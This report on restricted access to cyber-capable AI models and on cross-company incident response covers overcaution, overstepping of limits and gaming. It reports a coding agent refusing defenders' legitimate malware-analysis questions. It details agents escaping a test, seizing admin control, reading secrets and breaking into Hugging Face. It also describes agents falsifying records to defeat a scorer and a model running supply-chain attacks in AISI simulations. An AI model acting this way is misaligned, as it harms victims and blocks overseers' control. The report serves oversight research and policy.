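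Individuals go through a government ID check and "know-your-customer" checks like those of a bank, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 October they have also needed a physical security key, a small device for logging in. This requirement is sensible because a stolen password alone no longer gives a criminal a trusted account, and several of the attackers in Anthropic's September report used stolen credentials to reach AI models.

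OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that these checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work together with its other safeguards. A developer can confirm an applicant's identity without knowing how they will use the access. One of the Chinese students in Anthropic's report had worked for a security company and might have written a convincing application. The main benefit of an identity check may be that the developer knows the real name of an attacker who misuses the access.

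### Google, Microsoft and Amazon as gatekeepers

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so they also play a part in these controls. A customer on Google's or Microsoft's service must link its cloud account to Anthropic's verification system before it can apply to the programme. On Google's main AI platform, it must also accept extra safety terms and agree to share data with Anthropic. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet let people review the conversations that automated checks flag, so for now Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers who already have an exemption from data storage.

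Oddly, that rule means the Bedrock customers who can get fewer restrictions are the ones whose conversations Anthropic does not keep. Anthropic has presumably vetted them closely, and it plans a system that will monitor conversations inside a customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, monitoring depends partly on which company sells the model.

### How long a head start lasts

The main argument for restricting access to a model is that defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. This head start lasts from when defenders get the model until attackers get similar abilities by any route, such as a stolen copy, a reliable jailbreak, a less careful developer or an open-weight model.

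Open-weight models limit how far developers can control access, because no developer can take back weights once they are released. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in general ability by taking each open-weight model's score and finding the first public closed model that had matched it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

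Open-weight models seem to be further behind closed models on cyber tasks than on general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well on Epoch AI's cyber index as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This is at the upper end of AISI's July estimate of four to seven months. Epoch AI estimates that the average gap in general ability in 2026 is four months. The cyber estimates are the better guide for judging a head start in cyber defence.

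If the gap for Mythos Preview is six to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would appear in October or November 2026. It may take longer because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend, but forecasts of a long lead have a poor record. In May, Anthropic's chief executive said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Moonshot released a strong rival model ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

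Attackers don't always need a model as strong as the defenders'. An October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users. Defenders lose their head start on such flaws once the fix is public, and users are safe only if the update reaches them before an exploit does.

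### How many repairs fit into it

Suppose that a restricted model finds flaws in open-source software, and that maintainers repair 100 a month, about the recent pace for Anthropic's findings. It takes six weeks to find and check the first flaws and write patches for them. Users then need some time to install each patch. The number of repairs that protect users before the head start ends is

repairs per month × (length of the head start – delay before a patch is installed).

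With all times in months, and the six weeks counted as 1.5, the results are:

| Head start | Patches released | Installed in time, if users take two months | Installed in time, if users take a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 150 | 0 | 125 |
| 6.5 months | 500 | 300 | 475 |
| 12 months | 1,050 | 850 | 1,025 |

A three-month head start does not help users who take two months to update, because the first patches reach them after it has ended. Doubling the number of maintainers would not change that. Faster installation would help these users more than extra repairs until the head start is comfortably longer than the time they take to update.

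Even a long head start leaves most flaws unpatched. At the recent pace of about 650 reports a month, maintainers would receive about 4,200 reports in six and a half months and patch 500 of the flaws. Three security organisations said in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that companies are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

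The head start is still worth having because each installed patch keeps working after attackers catch up, and every new restricted model gives defenders another lead. But in this example, extending the restriction by a month without speeding up repairs adds at most 100 repairs. Paying for enough reviewers to raise the rate from 100 to 200 repairs a month would add 300 over a head start of six and a half months, even if users are slow to install patches.

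### Moonshot's cut

Moonshot couldn't rely on restricted access for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it intended to publish the weights. Instead, it removed cyberattack material from the training data. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

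The cut doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, and the effect compounds over a long attack. If an attack takes five tasks like those in the test, with one try at each, the chance of completing all five falls from about 61 to 35 per cent (0.905⁵ and 0.81⁵). But if the attacker gets two independent tries at each task, the weakened model's success rate per task rises to 96 per cent, above the original model's 90.5 per cent with one try.

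There are other reasons to doubt that it will hold back a determined group. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The base presumably still contains whatever information about attacks K3 had learned. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on hacking material. The released model is far better at hacking than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of a dangerous ability but didn't stop it.

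Even so, few developers of open-weight models have done as much. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes Moonshot's cut as a response to growing fear of AI-powered hacking. Moonshot also showed that a company can measure the effect of such a cut and publish the result. Other developers could go further by removing the material before training the base model and asking an outside tester how cheaply someone could restore the ability.

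### Defenders who can't get help

Restrictions also fail when they block defenders. AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent about a worm that stole credentials from the agent's users. It asked which files the worm searched and where it sent the stolen data, which defenders need to know to contain it. The agent refused and linked to the verification programme. A classifier can easily mistake such questions for an attacker's.

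Anthropic now includes malware analysis in its Defense tier and promises applicants a decision in about two days. Even that quick a decision would be very slow for an organisation under attack, so a hospital should apply before it has an incident. It should also test in advance whether the model will do the work, because both developers warn that approved users may still meet refusals. Defenders should keep an open-weight model ready as a backup, since the people who wrote the worm can use one too.

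The rules for larger teams can also cause trouble during an emergency. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its limit of 75 Red Team users loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. A company that adds responders in a hurry could go over the limit and cut off its whole team. A short grace period for declared incidents, with extra monitoring, would remove this danger at little risk.

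Trusted users can lose access through no fault of their own. In its Daybreak troubleshooting guide, OpenAI apologises for removing access from some individual Blue accounts after it corrected a technical issue in its verification process, and calls this its own error. The researchers still had to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access. Checking again was reasonable if OpenAI doubted their identity, but it could have given them a week's notice, or let those with a record of honest work continue under closer monitoring, so that nobody lost the tool during an investigation.

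### Who gets left out

The conditions for access favour organisations that are already well protected. Most British businesses in the survey that Murphy and Stone cite lacked two-factor authentication, so they would fail Anthropic's basic security requirement. From 15 December 2026, the Defense tier will require two-factor authentication that resists phishing. These rules protect the public from stolen accounts, and a small water utility would be safer if it met them. But the utility is likely to get the model later than a bank, though it may need the model more.

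Money has become less of an obstacle. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens after the free credits ran out, according to Anthropic, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8. Staff are harder to find. A utility with one computer technician may qualify for Defense access but have nobody to check what the model finds. It would probably gain more from a security company that uses the model on its behalf, which Anthropic allows through separate approvals for services.

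Access also depends on location. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, where people can use ChatGPT but cannot get trusted access. Even after its expansion in June, Project Glasswing left out most of the world's countries, although Techzine reports that NATO and the European Union's cyber agency got access. A power company in a poor country may run the same control software as one in Germany but have fewer people to protect it.

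Anthropic says that eligibility depends partly on a country's laws, the risk that someone will pass the abilities on, and the risk that a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. These risks are real, but refusing a hospital because of its government's conduct leaves its patients less protected, so developers should offer such hospitals scans and patches even when they cannot offer the model.

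### Who should choose

A few unelected private companies are therefore choosing who gets the best defences first, and some of the organisations they choose are their own investors, suppliers or large customers. Amazon and Google, for instance, were launch partners in Glasswing and also sell Anthropic's models. A company that gets early access can repair its products before its competitors know what to look for.

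The companies can reasonably answer that somebody has to choose who gets access if a general release is too dangerous, and that only the developer can act on the first day. Anthropic says it wants to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can", and it expanded access from about 50 organisations in April to open applications in October. Repairs to shared software also protect people who never had access. When maintainers fix a cryptography library, a clinic in Malawi that installs the update benefits as much as a bank in New York. These repairs don't fix software that an organisation wrote for itself, or mistakes in how it set up its network.

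The US government also helps decide who gets access. It takes part in reviewing every application for Anthropic's Specialized tier. Its export controls temporarily cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic then announced that it had restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations". Government involvement makes the decisions more accountable to American voters, but for a power company outside the US it adds a second gatekeeper, which may have its own reasons to delay.

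The present system's main weakness is that applicants have little protection against a bad decision. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain which check caused it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it judges the new application itself. Both companies could publish how many organisations apply and how many they accept, by country, sector and size. They could also give reasons for refusals unless doing so would help an impostor, and let someone outside the company hear appeals.

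Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually run large projects like Glasswing. Such a body could set common criteria, so a hospital would prove its identity once rather than to each developer. It would need members from outside the United States to be fair to foreign applicants, and it would have to decide quickly, because in the example above a month's delay means 100 fewer repairs. Developers would probably have to keep the power to suspend an account immediately, with the body reviewing the suspension afterwards.

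## Responding when an incident crosses company lines

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment during a test of cyber ability and broke into Hugging Face. No access programme could have prevented this, because the intruders were the developer's own models. Hugging Face could not identify the intruder, and OpenAI did not know that its models had attacked anyone. The two companies took a week after the attack ended to work out that they were investigating the same incident.

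### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break in; staff detect and remove them | Does not notice |
| 16 | Discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it | Learns of the attack from the disclosure |
| 17 | – | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
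| 19 | – | Gets an alert about its own systems and starts stopping the tests |
| 20 | Confirms that stolen credentials match | Finds the link and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | – | Says publicly that its models were responsible |

News reports give other dates, some starting the attack on 9 July, but most of the differences depend on whether the preparation is counted. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later Hugging Face timeline that runs from 9 to 13 July and includes two days in which the agents prepared the attack from other companies' services. OpenAI dates the first leak of Hugging Face's secrets to the early hours of 11 July. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf gave the same day in a Reuters report that Security Affairs summarised.

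Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not contact Hugging Face until 20 July. OpenAI says it first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but with an ordinary customer's question. The companies first discussed OpenAI's agents on 20 July.

The time of detection is less certain. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday. Hugging Face's wording is better evidence, but both could be right if an automatic alert went off at the weekend and staff acted on it on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

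Hugging Face responded well once it noticed the attack. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and told law enforcement. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands, so the company used an open-weight model and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. It went public three days after the attack ended, advised users to replace their access tokens, and admitted that it was still checking whether customers' data was affected.

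### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the intrusion. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchange messages with other agents and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a run of the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service. They rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet early the next day.

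The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the messages between agents. OpenAI's report explains that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. If engineers deal with an outage while researchers deal with an odd message, nobody may see that both have the same cause. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some signs should have led to an earlier response.

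Hugging Face could also have had a warning. On 26 May, in separate work, OpenAI's agents found six exposed access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create material on the site. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents were also probing the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI found no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July attack. Still, if OpenAI had understood the activity and reported it to Hugging Face then, Hugging Face would have had more than six weeks to look for weak points.

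Even when an alert was recognised, the response was too slow. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took over part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

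Under new rules, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff had treated the alarm of 19 July that way, they would have paused the activity at about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to tests like this one. It says the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring during the investigation with this incident in mind, so catching the same incident again is an easy test. Staff can also receive a warning and still let a test continue, as they did after the June alert.

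### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI invited researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. These were not 700 different AI systems, because each agent was a separate run of a model, and one internal research model did most of the work.

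The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the attack lasted six days and that OpenAI called METR's count accurate. The six days, from 8 to 13 July, match the period of activity on the message board, but METR dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face itself to 11 July.

The review also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI and Hugging Face had said in July that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not help them.

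The agents did less damage than their number might suggest. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and found that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to cyber tests. However, OpenAI reports that the agents also ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agents sent every destructive command to the company's cloud systems only as a simulation. An intruder that wanted to cause damage could have done far more with the same access.

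Three reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 in free model credits. They had about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning, far too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. METR also admits that some of its judgement calls took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers.

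The most important limit is that METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, its remedies or the earlier incidents in training, so its report cannot explain why staff let the test continue in June. OpenAI has not explained this either, saying only that it is still reviewing its procedures. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has also not published the instructions it gave the agents. The company has not named one of the outside services the agents used. CyberScoop reported in August that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena.

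### Anthropic's incidents and a simulated attack

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It disclosed three incidents in July in which its models took unauthorised actions during cyber tests, with their usual cyber safeguards off. In one, an outside company had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for several weeks. Most of that training has resumed with new safeguards, but some high-risk environments remain paused until Anthropic reviews them or updates its monitoring.

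Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security goals before it could return to its old job. This rule is better than a pause of fixed length because product work restarts when the problem is fixed, although Anthropic itself judges whether a team has met its goals.

When an outside tester runs a model, the developer, the tester and any victim may each hold only part of the evidence. The contract between the developer and the tester should therefore specify who watches the test, who can stop it and who warns the victim.

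The next incident could have many more victims if it is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests that AISI published in September. AISI had asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation, but in 29.2 per cent of runs it carried out a full attack on simulated open-source projects outside the task. It invented identities to submit malicious code and sometimes argued against accurate security reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a full attack in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests.

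In the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when AISI told the model plainly that anything not listed was off limits. The true rate could plausibly be about 3 to 19 per cent, which is still too high for a developer that launches thousands of agents. The model often asked for permission first, but it sometimes treated as approval an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. A test system should therefore answer such requests with a clear no unless a person has approved them.

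No real project was at risk, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers. The model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. But a real attack of this kind would be harder to trace than the one on Hugging Face, because volunteer maintainers would see several apparently helpful contributors, with no sign that a developer's test was behind them.

### A procedure for the next incident

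Hugging Face had useful clues about its intruder. Wolf told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder browsed cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a human attacker could sell, and according to the first disclosure, its tools resembled a security research system. If every frontier developer had a staffed contact for suspected agent attacks, Hugging Face could have asked a dozen of them that week whether they were running a security test. An answer by 17 July would have come two days before the agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems.

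The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement could not provide this contact because Hugging Face is not a member. OpenAI is now defining who coordinates notices to affected companies, but its published plan does not include an industry-wide contact list.

A victim also needs a way to recognise another company's agent. Developers could attach a signed label to all internet traffic from their tests, but the agents reached Hugging Face through another organisation's server, where the label could have been lost. Developers could also plant unique codes in their test material and let a trusted organisation look them up. An agent might delete the codes, and a criminal might copy them to frame a developer, so a match would justify contacting the developer but would not prove that its agent was responsible. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server, although OpenAI's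 report does not give the date of that discovery. The August open letter called for developers to make agents traceable, but OpenAI's plan contains no shared method for this.

Developers need to keep logs long enough to trace an incident back to its start. OpenAI traced the first unusual file back to 20 April, 91 days before it found the link to Hugging Face. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost the evidence from April and May. Six months would be a sensible minimum for tests, where no customer's privacy is at stake. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, so developers also need a second copy that the agents cannot change. OpenAI is adding monitoring on individual machines and improving its collection of security logs, but has not announced a minimum period for keeping logs.

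Once OpenAI and Hugging Face talked, they quickly established who was responsible through a joint investigation, which neither could have done alone. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI later contributed to Hugging Face's detailed account of the attack. Companies could agree in advance how to compare stolen credentials, account names and times without sharing their customers' data.

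Outside review is useful because a victim may still depend on the responsible company for much of the evidence. OpenAI brought in METR within about ten days of finding the link, and Anthropic plans to work with METR too. These are the clearest signs that outside review is becoming a practice. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to look for root causes, ideally by removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Reviewers should also be able to interview the staff who received the early warnings, since studying only the agents would miss the decision to keep the test running.

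Public statements also need prompt, visible corrections. OpenAI added dated updates to its first announcement, including one explaining that it had never intended to release the "pre-release" model. Hugging Face also corrected its account, but Forlini reports that it did so quietly. The correction made clear that the cloud company Modal had not been hacked and that the agents had used an unsecured application belonging to one of Modal's customers. Modal's other customers might have read the first version and never learned that it was wrong. Hugging Face could easily have added a dated note at the top.

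### Who must be told

Three laws require developers to report some incidents to governments:

| Law | Whom the developer tells | Deadline | Did it apply in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Possibly |
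| New York's RAISE Act | State authorities | 72 hours | No, it takes effect in January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice | Perhaps for GPT-5.6 Sol |

California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face intrusion caused none of these. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. The falsified records might still qualify, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small and aimed at the scorer. But it has called the incident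 a "warning shot" about losing control of AI, which would make it awkward to argue that the risk had not increased.

If the law did apply, OpenAI had 15 days, until 4 August, to report what it discovered on 20 July. Even if the 15 days had started with the 27 June alert, they would have ended on 12 July, a day after the break-in. The state keeps these reports out of public records, so OpenAI's public statements are not evidence of whether it filed one.

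New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would have been more useful because, counted from 27 June, it would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. But OpenAI's staff did not think the June activity was serious enough to stop the test, so they probably would not have reported it.

In Europe, reporting duties depend largely on which model did what. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, and OpenAI never intended to sell the internal model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also notes that the reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, was a commercial model, and its agents ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data. If that counted as a serious breach, the code of practice OpenAI has signed would have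 required a report by 25 July. The EU should base the reporting duty on the harm, not on whether the model is for sale, because a duty that covers only a small part of an attack makes little sense.

None of these laws requires a developer to notify the victim when its model attacks another company. OpenAI did so on the day it found the link, but a less cooperative developer might wait for legal advice. Requiring developers to warn the victim within a day of having good reason to suspect an attack would close that gap. This requirement would not have helped before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet suspect anything.

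Schneier asks why OpenAI has not faced charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. The Act's main offences require intentional access to a computer without permission. A prosecutor would have a harder case against OpenAI than against Robert Morris, because Morris released the worm deliberately, while nobody at OpenAI appears to have chosen Hugging Face as a target.

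Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but the pledge sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web. If it had existed in July, it would have given OpenAI a reason to alert the other signatories once it knew what had happened, but it would not have helped OpenAI find out sooner. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Meta had reported an incident in the summer in which its models, like OpenAI's, escaped a test.
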